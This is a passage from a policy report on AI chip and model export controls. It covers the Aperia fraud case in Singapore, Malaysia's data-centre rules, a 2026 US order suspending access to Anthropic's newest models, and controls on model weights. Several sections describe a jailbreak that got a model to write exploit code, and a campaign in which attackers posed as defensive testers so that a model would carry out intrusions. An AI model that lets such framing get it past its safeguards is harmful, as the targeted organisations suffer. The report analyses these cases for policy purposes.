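Singapore's case centres on that kind of statement. After an anonymous tip-off, police and customs officers raided several premises in February 2025 and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud that month, in cases involving about $390 million, according to CNA's *3 men accused of fraud linked to movement of Nvidia chips*. Two of them, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were executives of Aperia, a group of technology companies. They allegedly assured Dell and Super Micro that the servers would go only to the authorised end users. The third, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that the company Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them out.

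Prosecutors have since added Aperia's chief financial officer and a third supplier, Asus, to the case. CNA's *Tech firm CEO charged with laundering S$38 million in bungalow purchase* reported that the alleged lies appeared in the end-use certification forms that suppliers ask buyers to complete. Under US export rules, such a form mainly helps the supplier show that it checked its customer. In Singapore, a lie on the same form can lead to a fraud charge against the buyer. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a server reached China or that anyone broke US law.

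In November 2026 prosecutors extended the case to later buyers, charging a fifth person, Shi Bingjie, and two companies with acquiring the proceeds of crime. The companies had bought 917 servers from Aperia International for more than $100 million, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. Police allege that the companies had reasonable grounds to believe Aperia had obtained the servers by fraud. If the courts accept this, companies that buy second-hand servers in Singapore will have good reason to ask what the first buyer promised.

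Five people and six companies now face charges, all unproven. Wei and the Aperia companies deny wrongdoing and want the court to consider what they call "regulatory flux", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027. The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, but the government said in 2025 that it did not know whether they had stayed there.

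### What local investigators can do

Both countries have enforcement powers on their own territory that BIS lacks there. Malaysia's 2010 bill lets authorised officers enter and search premises, demand records, copy computer data, seize goods and arrest suspects. In the Aperia case, Singapore's police used similar powers to seize about S$1 million from bank accounts and block the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million. BIS could not have frozen the proceeds of past sales in a Singapore bank, though it could have cut Aperia off from future exports.

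A willing host government can share some of this access. American officials carried out the June 2025 check on Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities and interviewed one of the company's executives in Singapore, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The Commerce Department had opened its investigation in 2024, so if the two governments had routinely exchanged the names of companies under investigation, they could have started working together months earlier, when Singapore began its own investigation.

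Local investigators can raid offices, but they also depend on foreign evidence to prove that someone lied. In the Aperia case, prosecutors told a court in June 2025 that police needed more time to review documents and obtain replies from overseas (Yong, *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned*). Singapore met a similar obstacle when it asked for Super Micro's records on Megaspeed, which are in California.

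### Conduct that local law does not reach

The laws in both countries work best against smuggling and false statements. Before the November 2026 rule, an honest data centre could give Chinese companies access to the same chips without breaking them:

| Conduct | Position under local law |
|---|---|
| Importing AI chips into Malaysia | Lawful, with no permit needed |
| Sending them out of Malaysia without notice | An offence in at least some cases |
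| Giving Malaysian customs false information | An offence under the Customs Act 1967 |
| Naming a false end user to a supplier from Singapore | Fraud, according to prosecutors |
| Renting computing power to a Chinese company from either country | Generally lawful |

In June 2025 MITI said that local data centres could make their own commercial decisions about leasing, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). Malaysia did not require them to disclose their end users. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reported an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The estimate is rough and not all of that capacity runs AI, but a customer needs only about one megawatt of H100s to reach the American threshold.

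The Malaysian government has a financial interest in letting data centres rent to Chinese companies. It has approved about RM386 billion of investment in data centres and AI infrastructure since 2021. A ban on smuggling costs it little, because a chip that leaves the country brings no further rent or electricity sales, but banning rentals to Chinese companies would remove tenants from buildings already in use.

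### Reactions to the November 2026 rule

Neither government retaliated or told its companies to resist. Johari said operators that wanted American chips had to follow American rules, and that he would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially explained the requirements. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said, "We will comply."

Malaysia went further with companies that the United States had blacklisted, promising to tell data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Less than two weeks earlier, MITI had repeated that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls. The promise suggests that a supplier country can use its leverage to get a recipient to apply controls that the recipient does not accept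 a legal duty to enforce.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, repeated the established position that "we are not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries". He offered to facilitate American checks on chip use and said the government already knew how advanced chips in Singapore were deployed, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. He expected the country to cope with losing some transhipment trade and was more worried about supplies for local companies.

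Those companies have reason to complain, because they cannot use the exemption for American-owned operators. Ramkishen Rajan, a professor at the National University of Singapore, said that "two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules" (The Business Times, *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*). Singtel, the Singaporean telecoms company, expected little effect on its AI service, which has only local customers and has already installed two-thirds of its planned capacity, though it must still get clearance for the rest. Digital Realty, an American competitor, thought it might gain an advantage.

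The effect in Malaysia looked more serious. The Rakyat Post reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told Dell and Super Micro to suspend shipments of AI servers to Malaysian buyers, and that regional cloud executives had found no instructions on how to apply for a licence. Shares in YTL Power, a local data-centre operator, fell 10.4% that day. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in its worst case, a six-month disruption and the postponement of a quarter of construction could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027. Analysts at Kenanga, another bank, expected demand to shift towards American operators, whose projects would keep builders busy.

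### Whether recipients gain by legislating

Malaysia's permit rule and Singapore's prosecution did not keep either country off the November list. However, the restrictions reported in July 2025 did not take effect for another sixteen months. Malaysia's rule may have contributed to that delay, although Washington was also slow to issue chip rules for other reasons. BIS will consider a country's export controls and cooperation when it decides on licences, so the two countries' measures could still lead to faster or more frequent approvals, but by early December it was too soon to tell.

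Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on 17 November, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access", according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. The UAE had obtained licence-free access for named recipients four months earlier, and BIS cited the country's investment and military help alongside its export controls. A government comparing these cases could reasonably conclude that investment and military cooperation matter more than a permit rule.

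The exemption for American companies weakens the incentive further because it applies regardless of the host country's law. Amazon can receive chips in Malaysia whether or not Malaysia passes its disclosure bill. A Malaysian-owned competitor would have to make the new disclosures and would still need an American licence.

Disclosure carries a risk for the host as well. Once a ministry knows which data centres serve large Chinese customers, it must either share the names, and may lose the investment, or withhold them and risk being accused of tolerating evasion. Until November 2026, it was safer not to ask. The American threat to punish countries that tolerate evasion makes not asking riskier, but sharing the names could still lose the host investment. Because most operators have signed confidentiality agreements, Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, has called for a secure reporting system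 that would identify affected facilities without exposing commercial secrets.

BIS could improve the bargain by publishing what a country must do to leave the list. It could also let locally owned companies use the reporting exemption if their government controls re-exports, records chip imports and shares the results. Malaysian operators would then have a reason to support the disclosure bill. But BIS would be relying on Malaysian enforcement, so it would probably want the courts to uphold the permit rule first.

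## The June 2026 order on foreign access to Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models. The order covered hosted models, which customers use over the internet without receiving a copy, whereas Malaysia's permit and Singapore's fraud charges concern hardware that a buyer has received. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, and the department lifted the order 18 days after issuing it.

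### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for general use, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

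Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration maintains that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

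Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes his demand that the company apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. The order covered deemed exports, so it barred a Canadian engineer in Seattle, as well as one in Toronto, from using the models. It also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

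According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not set out the evidence for that risk. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

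### Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An IP address can show that a user is in Seattle, but not whether she is American or Canadian. Anthropic faced penalties for every mistake and had no time to build a verification system, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

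Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It later tested the exploit from Amazon's report on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could reproduce it.

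Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and published them to defend it. If the results are right, keeping Fable 5 from a Chinese intelligence service did not deprive the service of anything this particular jailbreak could provide. Commerce may have feared that similar prompts would unlock far more, since Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic reports that no tester had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of such abilities.

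### Partners first, then the public

On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order with a second letter, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) reports that more than 100 organisations were approved, all of them American. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in force.

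Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, according to Anthropic. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier that, by the company's figures, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
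|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign employees |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide, with the new classifier | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Foreign Glasswing partners therefore still had no access to Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. No published rule required Anthropic to wait for the government's agreement, but it had just received one such order and had good reason to avoid another.

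### What the trusted partners had to do

When a list of approved partners replaced the ban by nationality, the user's employer came to matter more than her nationality. A Canadian analyst at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 from 26 June, although the first letter had barred her. An American at an unlisted company still couldn't, because Anthropic restored the model only for the approved organisations. The list was also far easier for Anthropic to check, because a supplier can confirm that an account belongs to a particular company without establishing the citizenship of everyone who logs in.

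Anthropic described the partners as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and Mythos 5 was meant for defensive work. But the passages of the letter that journalists published impose no new duties on the partners, such as reporting on that use, admitting inspectors or getting consent before sharing results with a foreign client. A validated end user of chips under the AI Diffusion Rule would have had to accept much more extensive duties.

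Most of the known commitments are Anthropic's. Lutnick recorded its promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Anthropic's own list, which combines existing work with new proposals, is more specific:

- government testers get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- Anthropic quickly reports significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse to the government;
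- it sets aside staff and computing power for joint research;
- it works with the government and its competitors on a shared, voluntary security standard.

OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement without a public order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said it had given the government the partners' names.

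### The legal basis

The first letter was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds for it. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

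Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing such a risk, but it knows of no precedent for requiring licences on that ground for every foreign person, regardless of country or use. The department could answer that a Chinese intelligence service might work through a front company in Canada. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any powerful software.

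It is also unclear what the department was controlling. The EAR cover goods, software and technology, and define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. Lutnick did not name that item. The AI Diffusion Rule had controlled model weights, but his letter named the models themselves.

It is also unclear whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export. In its older advice on cloud services, BIS said that access did not. Mayer Brown offers a narrower reading, in which the department was concerned with the models' offensive output and the export is the exploit code a model writes. That might be a firmer legal basis, but it would cover only a small share of the models' answers.

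Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, partly on the ground that it exceeded the government's authority. The department then lifted the controls, which left little for a court to block, so the legal question will probably return with the next such order. The November rule on rented computing power has a safer legal basis because it ties its licence requirement to the chips.

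Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical criteria in a part of its control list reserved for new items. Every developer would then face the same test. The June letter bound only Anthropic, although Anthropic says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities.

### What a supplier can enforce on a hosted model

Once a chip has reached a data centre in Johor, the seller can only threaten to withhold future chips. The supplier of a hosted model can end a customer's access at any time. It can also keep records of use. Anthropic, for example, requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks. Checking compliance after delivery takes inspectors and location checks for chips, but the supplier of a hosted model can do it largely with its own software.

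The supplier can also change the product after customers start using it. Anthropic met the government's concern by training a new classifier and applying it to every user at once. Nobody could have changed thousands of installed chips in the same way to make them refuse one kind of work.

The order is weak because it depends on knowing who the users are. The November chip rule concerns customers who rent hundreds of chips, and a data centre has few enough of them to investigate each one. A popular model has hundreds of millions of users, many of them individuals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider internal controls that check users' nationality. Such checks would be expensive and intrusive with so many users, and anyone with a borrowed account could still get past them.

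Even a perfect passport check would not cover the people whom users serve. If an American software firm builds a service on Fable 5 and sells it to a bank in Shanghai, Anthropic sees requests from the American firm and may not learn about the bank unless the firm discloses its customers. Anthropic also cannot know when an employee copies an answer into an email. It could require business customers to check their own users, as BIS suggests for chip buyers, but it would then depend on those customers' honesty.

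*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, discusses an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used ordinary commercial accounts and told the model it was doing defensive security testing. The model carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. People willing to lie to the model about their purpose would presumably lie about their nationality too. Anthropic did catch them, but the account is the company's own, and nobody has independently verified how far the campaign succeeded.

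### Woodward and Rogoyski on revocable access

Woodward and Rogoyski treat the June order as proof that any country without its own frontier developer, even an American ally, can lose access overnight. Companies that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time as everyone else, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic. Existing continuity plans did not cover this because they deal with suppliers that fail, and Anthropic was obeying the law. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

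They advise dependent countries to negotiate standing assurances, like those that governments seek for energy supplies:

- published criteria for when the producing country may restrict access;
- consultation before it does so;
- exemptions for allies;
- remedies for those who lose access.

Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend that countries run some models in data centres on their own territory. They put the cost for government and critical infrastructure at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A single cluster of 100,000 chips for training frontier models costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and few countries could keep replacing it. They suggest keeping an open-weight model in reserve, stored locally and tested regularly, so that a country cut off from a hosted model would lose only some of its capabilities. They also urge countries to pool computing facilities, train and keep skilled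 people, and continue investing in basic cyber security.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. The comparison explains why allies want alternatives. But Europe could build a full substitute for GPS, while Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries cannot match the frontier in AI, so those countries will depend more on guarantees than Europe did.

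Their example is Britain, whose Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain can pay for testing, local data centres and national models, but none of these guarantees that the US government will let an American company keep serving it.

The order is weaker evidence of discrimination against allies than some arguments imply. Americans also lost access to the models on 12 June. Allies fared worse than Americans only from 26 June, when the first approved organisations were all American. Affected customers kept Anthropic's older models, though they lost the newest capabilities and had to rebuild some of their work.

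### The case for a fast cut-off

Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that producing countries face a dilemma, because the abilities that justify restrictions are the ones allied defenders need. They say less about why a government might have to act within hours. If a jailbreak gave anyone with a Fable 5 account the full abilities of Mythos 5, a week's notice would prompt attackers to hurry. Prosecutors describe such a rush in the Super Micro case. A government can also reverse a loss of access later, unlike the theft of a hospital's records.

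Acting quickly has a drawback for defenders, however. Some organisations in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Booz Allen, a participant, said one analyst had used an earlier Mythos model to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. The organisations counted the vulnerabilities themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how serious they were. Even so, each week without the model probably left open some flaws that defenders would have found.

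Most of the proposed guarantees could coexist with an emergency power. Criteria, for example, can be published well before an emergency. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique added almost nothing to what other models could do, so it would score low on the first measure. A government would need its own testers to confirm a score, because a developer benefits from a low one.

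Allied exemptions would also work if governments agreed in advance which organisations to exempt. Lutnick needed two weeks to approve a list of American organisations during a crisis. With a standing list, allied cybersecurity agencies and power companies could have kept using Mythos 5 while officials examined Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this kind of priority access. It would be risky only if the leak came from an approved organisation's own account.

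In a real emergency, few governments would agree to consult a dozen allies before closing a dangerous gap, so allies would not believe a promise to do so. A government could more credibly promise to explain its decision to allies within two or three days, and to let any emergency order expire after a fixed period unless officials renewed it with reasons. In June, this would have given the department time to examine Amazon's evidence and required it to justify extending the order into a third week.

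The order's scope is harder to defend than its speed. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was as useful to American criminals as to foreign ones, so a ban by nationality did not fit the problem. The ban cut off all users only because Anthropic could not separate them by nationality. If the department wanted everyone to lose access until Anthropic had fixed the flaw, export control law was an odd way to do it. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

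### The rules in December 2026

As of early December, no published US rule required a licence for foreigners to use a hosted model. The November 2026 rule covers chips and servers, and the Remote Access Security Act is not yet law. Tam's *United States* describes federal policy on frontier models as mostly voluntary and notes that several bills with mandatory requirements have not yet passed.

The main federal process is the review of new models before release, which President Trump created by executive order on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the review, because the government can threaten a company with immediate export controls. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models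 remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). A coalition of groups from left and right asked for it to be published, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September adds commitments on internal controls. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones announced at the meeting concerns foreign users.

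In practice, access to the strongest cybersecurity models depends on the supplier's own checks and its dealings with the US government. On 1 December, unwire.hk reported that American public-sector security teams could now use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud service for the US government if they had passed Anthropic's verification programme and met further conditions. Foreign agencies have no comparable published procedure, and no assurance that the Commerce Department won't send another letter.

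Even allied governments might be unable to keep testing new models. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release in June. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether the unpublished framework stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments.

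## Copied model weights: the 2025 control, open releases and distillation

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because its customers never held the weights. A developer that hands over the weights cannot withdraw the model this way. The recipient can run it without the developer's help, and can pass on a copy while keeping its own.

The United States imposed its first export control on model weights in January 2025 and removed it in November 2026. In between, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model not far behind the best American ones. Anthropic and US officials accused Moonshot of training it partly on answers from Anthropic's models.

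### How long a copy takes

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up:

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 bits = 1.12 × 10¹³ bits = 1.4 terabytes

A link that carries 10 gigabits a second would transfer them in 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes. Webster and Xu, in *Kimi’s Tightrope*, put the package that Moonshot actually published at 1.56 terabytes. That would fit on a portable drive, or cross a network in the following times:

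| Link speed | Time to copy 1.56 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 21 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 3.5 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 35 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 144 days |

Since the original file stays in place, an inspector would have to look for traces of the copying. Network logs may show a large transfer, but whoever runs the network can edit the logs, and a copy made straight onto a drive never crosses the network. An inspector might find evidence of copying but cannot rule it out.

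Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights still needs hardware to run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model of K3's size needs at least 20 H100s, or three ordinary eight-chip servers. Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company can rent up to 757 H100s at a foreign data centre without needing a licence, enough to run about thirty such copies at once. Chip controls can therefore stop someone from offering a stolen model to millions of users, but they will hardly hinder a small team that wants to run it for its own use.

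### Why BIS controlled closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added ECCN 4E091 to its control list to cover the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. BIS reasoned that the weights are the valuable part of a model because competitors can often look up or reconstruct its design and code, whereas new weights require another expensive training run. It considered the risk of diversion greater for weights than for chips, since a thief could send copies anywhere "instantaneously".

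BIS feared that advanced models would help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and would support cyberattacks. It also wanted to slow the spread of the newest weights so that officials and developers could study each generation of models and work on safeguards before everyone had it. This aim is more modest and realistic than keeping the weights secret for good.

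The control put no new restrictions on using hosted models through apps or APIs. BIS expected foreigners to go on using even the most advanced models this way.

Open-weight models were exempt too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, explained that the exemption also covered any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations. There is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one, but the exemption also let a foreign company narrow the American control by releasing a stronger open-weight model.

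It also made the method of comparison important. If an open model performs as well as a closed one but took half as many operations to train, the closed model is no longer worth controlling when the two are compared by performance, but it still counts as more powerful and stays under control when they are compared by training operations. Moonshot claims that K3's design is about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, so the two methods could easily have produced different results.

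### Foreign-made weights and storage abroad

BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreigners trained outside the United States. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the rule, which treats a data centre with controlled chips as a kind of factory and the weights as its product. If an Indian company had trained a large enough closed model in Mumbai on Nvidia chips, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Brazil. Fine-tuning the model, or storing its numbers with fewer bits, would not have exempted it.

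This was a far-reaching duty on a foreign recipient of American chips, but BIS would have had great trouble enforcing it because weights do not pass through customs. The agency would probably have learned of a transfer only from the company, an informer or an intelligence service.

A licence exception let companies headquartered in the United States or one of its 18 favoured partners keep controlled weights in any country except Macau and those in Country Group D:5. The building had to meet three of the security guidelines written for validated end users. An American developer could therefore have installed its model in São Paulo to serve Brazilian customers, but would have needed a licence to give a São Paulo bank its own copy. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet the security guidelines, longer than for the rest of the rule, but by then BIS had been declining to enforce the rule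 for eight months.

BIS also advised cloud companies that helped train a covered model for a company headquartered outside the favoured group to ask whether the customer meant to export it. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, gave the example of an American cloud company that trains a model for the US subsidiary of a foreign firm and then hands over the weights. A cloud company that didn't ask risked a charge of aiding an illegal export. This was one of the more practical parts of the scheme, because very few customers train models of that size and the provider is already dealing with them when the weights are created.

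The November 2026 rule removed ECCN 4E091, the provision on foreign-made weights and the licence exception, according to Holland & Knight. BIS wrote that the 2025 rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so there is no record of a company applying for a licence to export weights under it, or of how BIS would have judged an application. The new rule's licence requirements cover chips, servers and related software and technology. One condition on weights remains in the policy on H200 sales to China. It restricts how Chinese cloud providers may pass on models trained on those chips.

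### Llama and the limits of a licence

A developer that publishes its weights usually attaches a licence, which is a private contract with everyone who downloads them. Meta's licence for its Llama models barred military uses and espionage. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work. They built it by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogues.

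Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could do very little else. The researchers had no account for Meta to close and did not need its updates, and a Chinese court was unlikely to stop the Chinese army from using a chatbot. Meta knew about the project only because the researchers had described it publicly.

ChatBIT probably had little military value. The model was old and weak even in 2024, and 100,000 dialogues is very little training data. The case matters more as a test of the licence. The Chinese army's researchers ignored its ban on military use, while lawyers for American defence agencies and their contractors would have respected it. The ban therefore mostly restrained the users Meta trusted more, until Meta changed its terms later in 2024 to let them use Llama.

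### What Kimi K3 put into the open

K3 is a much stronger model. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* says it trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the testing company Artificial Analysis rates it about level with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. Fable 5 had not been released six weeks before K3's launch, so anyone with enough hardware can now run a model close to those the leading American companies were selling that spring.

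Moonshot's licence for K3 restricts how companies make money from the model more than how they use it. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* describes terms based on the permissive MIT licence, with an extra condition for companies that sell access to models. Such a company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million a year. Webster and Xu call that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A company that runs K3 only for its own staff does not have to pay Moonshot.

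This condition has a much better chance of working than Meta's ban, because Amazon and Microsoft have assets, reputations and lawyers, and they sell their services openly. Moonshot was negotiating with both, and with Google, for up to 30% of the revenue they would earn from K3. But in August the unresolved points still included how to audit the number of tokens, the units of text by which hosts bill their customers. Moonshot can't see how much a host uses its model unless the host discloses it, just as an American chipmaker can't see what a buyer does with its servers.

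The commercial term also gives the US government some control it did not have before. An American cloud company can host an ordinary open-weight model without dealing with the developer, but to host K3 it has to make a deal with Moonshot, and the government could forbid that deal. Webster and Xu see this as a new risk for Moonshot, at a time when officials are debating how to discourage the use of Chinese models. A ban would cost Moonshot revenue and push American customers towards other hosts or models, but it would not remove copies of K3 from computers in Russia or Iran.

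### Training on another model's answers

Distillation can produce a rival model without copying the weights. A developer sends questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own large models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service. US officials accept that some distillation is legitimate but object to large-scale extraction, which they regard as theft of intellectual property.

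The 2025 control would not have prevented distillation. The stronger model's weights never leave the developer's servers, so no weights are exported, and BIS had not restricted API access.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected about 3.4 billion tokens, whereas developers train large models on trillions. Distillation on this scale could not replace ordinary training, but it could help a great deal in the final stage, when developers teach a model that already has broad knowledge to write code or carry out long tasks.

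After K3 appeared, Anthropic and US officials alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 as well. Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days in June and about two weeks in July before K3's launch. Training a model of K3's size from scratch takes far longer, so Fable 5's answers could have influenced only the last stage of K3's training.

Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture. Outsiders can inspect those changes because Moonshot has published the weights and a 47-page technical report. But the accusation is about what Moonshot trained the model on, and a company can design a better architecture and also train it on a rival's answers. Anthropic's evidence is also hard to judge from outside, because it consists largely of the company's own account records, and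 Anthropic gains commercially if customers distrust a cheaper competitor.

By late August, the government had mostly responded with threats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, and officials accused the company of acquiring Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot's post mentions tests on H200s, but that does not show smuggling, since Chinese companies could often rent such chips abroad at the time. An export blacklist could make it harder for Moonshot to get chips for its next model, but it would come too late to affect K3.

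### Keeping the developer in control of weights abroad

The best time to impose duties is before a foreign recipient gets a usable copy of the weights. In secured hosting, the developer stores its weights in a foreign data centre but controls who can read them. The local operator provides the building, electricity and guards, and its customers receive only the model's answers. A supplying government could require the operator to vet its staff, restrict physical access and report break-ins.

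The operator could also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. The limit can be low because text takes little bandwidth. A site that generates 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs to send only 0.32 megabits a second, and at that rate a thief would need about 15 months to copy K3. A site that generates a million tokens a second needs a limit a hundred times higher, which cuts the time to four and a half days. The measure therefore protects small sites much better than large ones, and it does not stop an employee who can reach the drives.

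Hardware-bound encryption would solve part of that problem. The weights stay encrypted on the drive, and the developer releases the key only to chips that pass attestation, a cryptographic identity check that inspectors could also use on smuggled servers. The chips decrypt the weights inside protected memory. Someone who copied the 1.56-terabyte file could not use it without those chips, so enforcement would depend on chips, which inspectors can count. The developer could also stop renewing the key if the operator broke its promises.

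However, an operator working with a hostile government would possess the machines and could attack them for months. Ansari's warning that no chip is tamper-proof against every attacker is more serious here than for location checks, because extracting decrypted weights once defeats most of the purpose of encrypting every other copy of that model, while defeating a location check may mean one missing chip.

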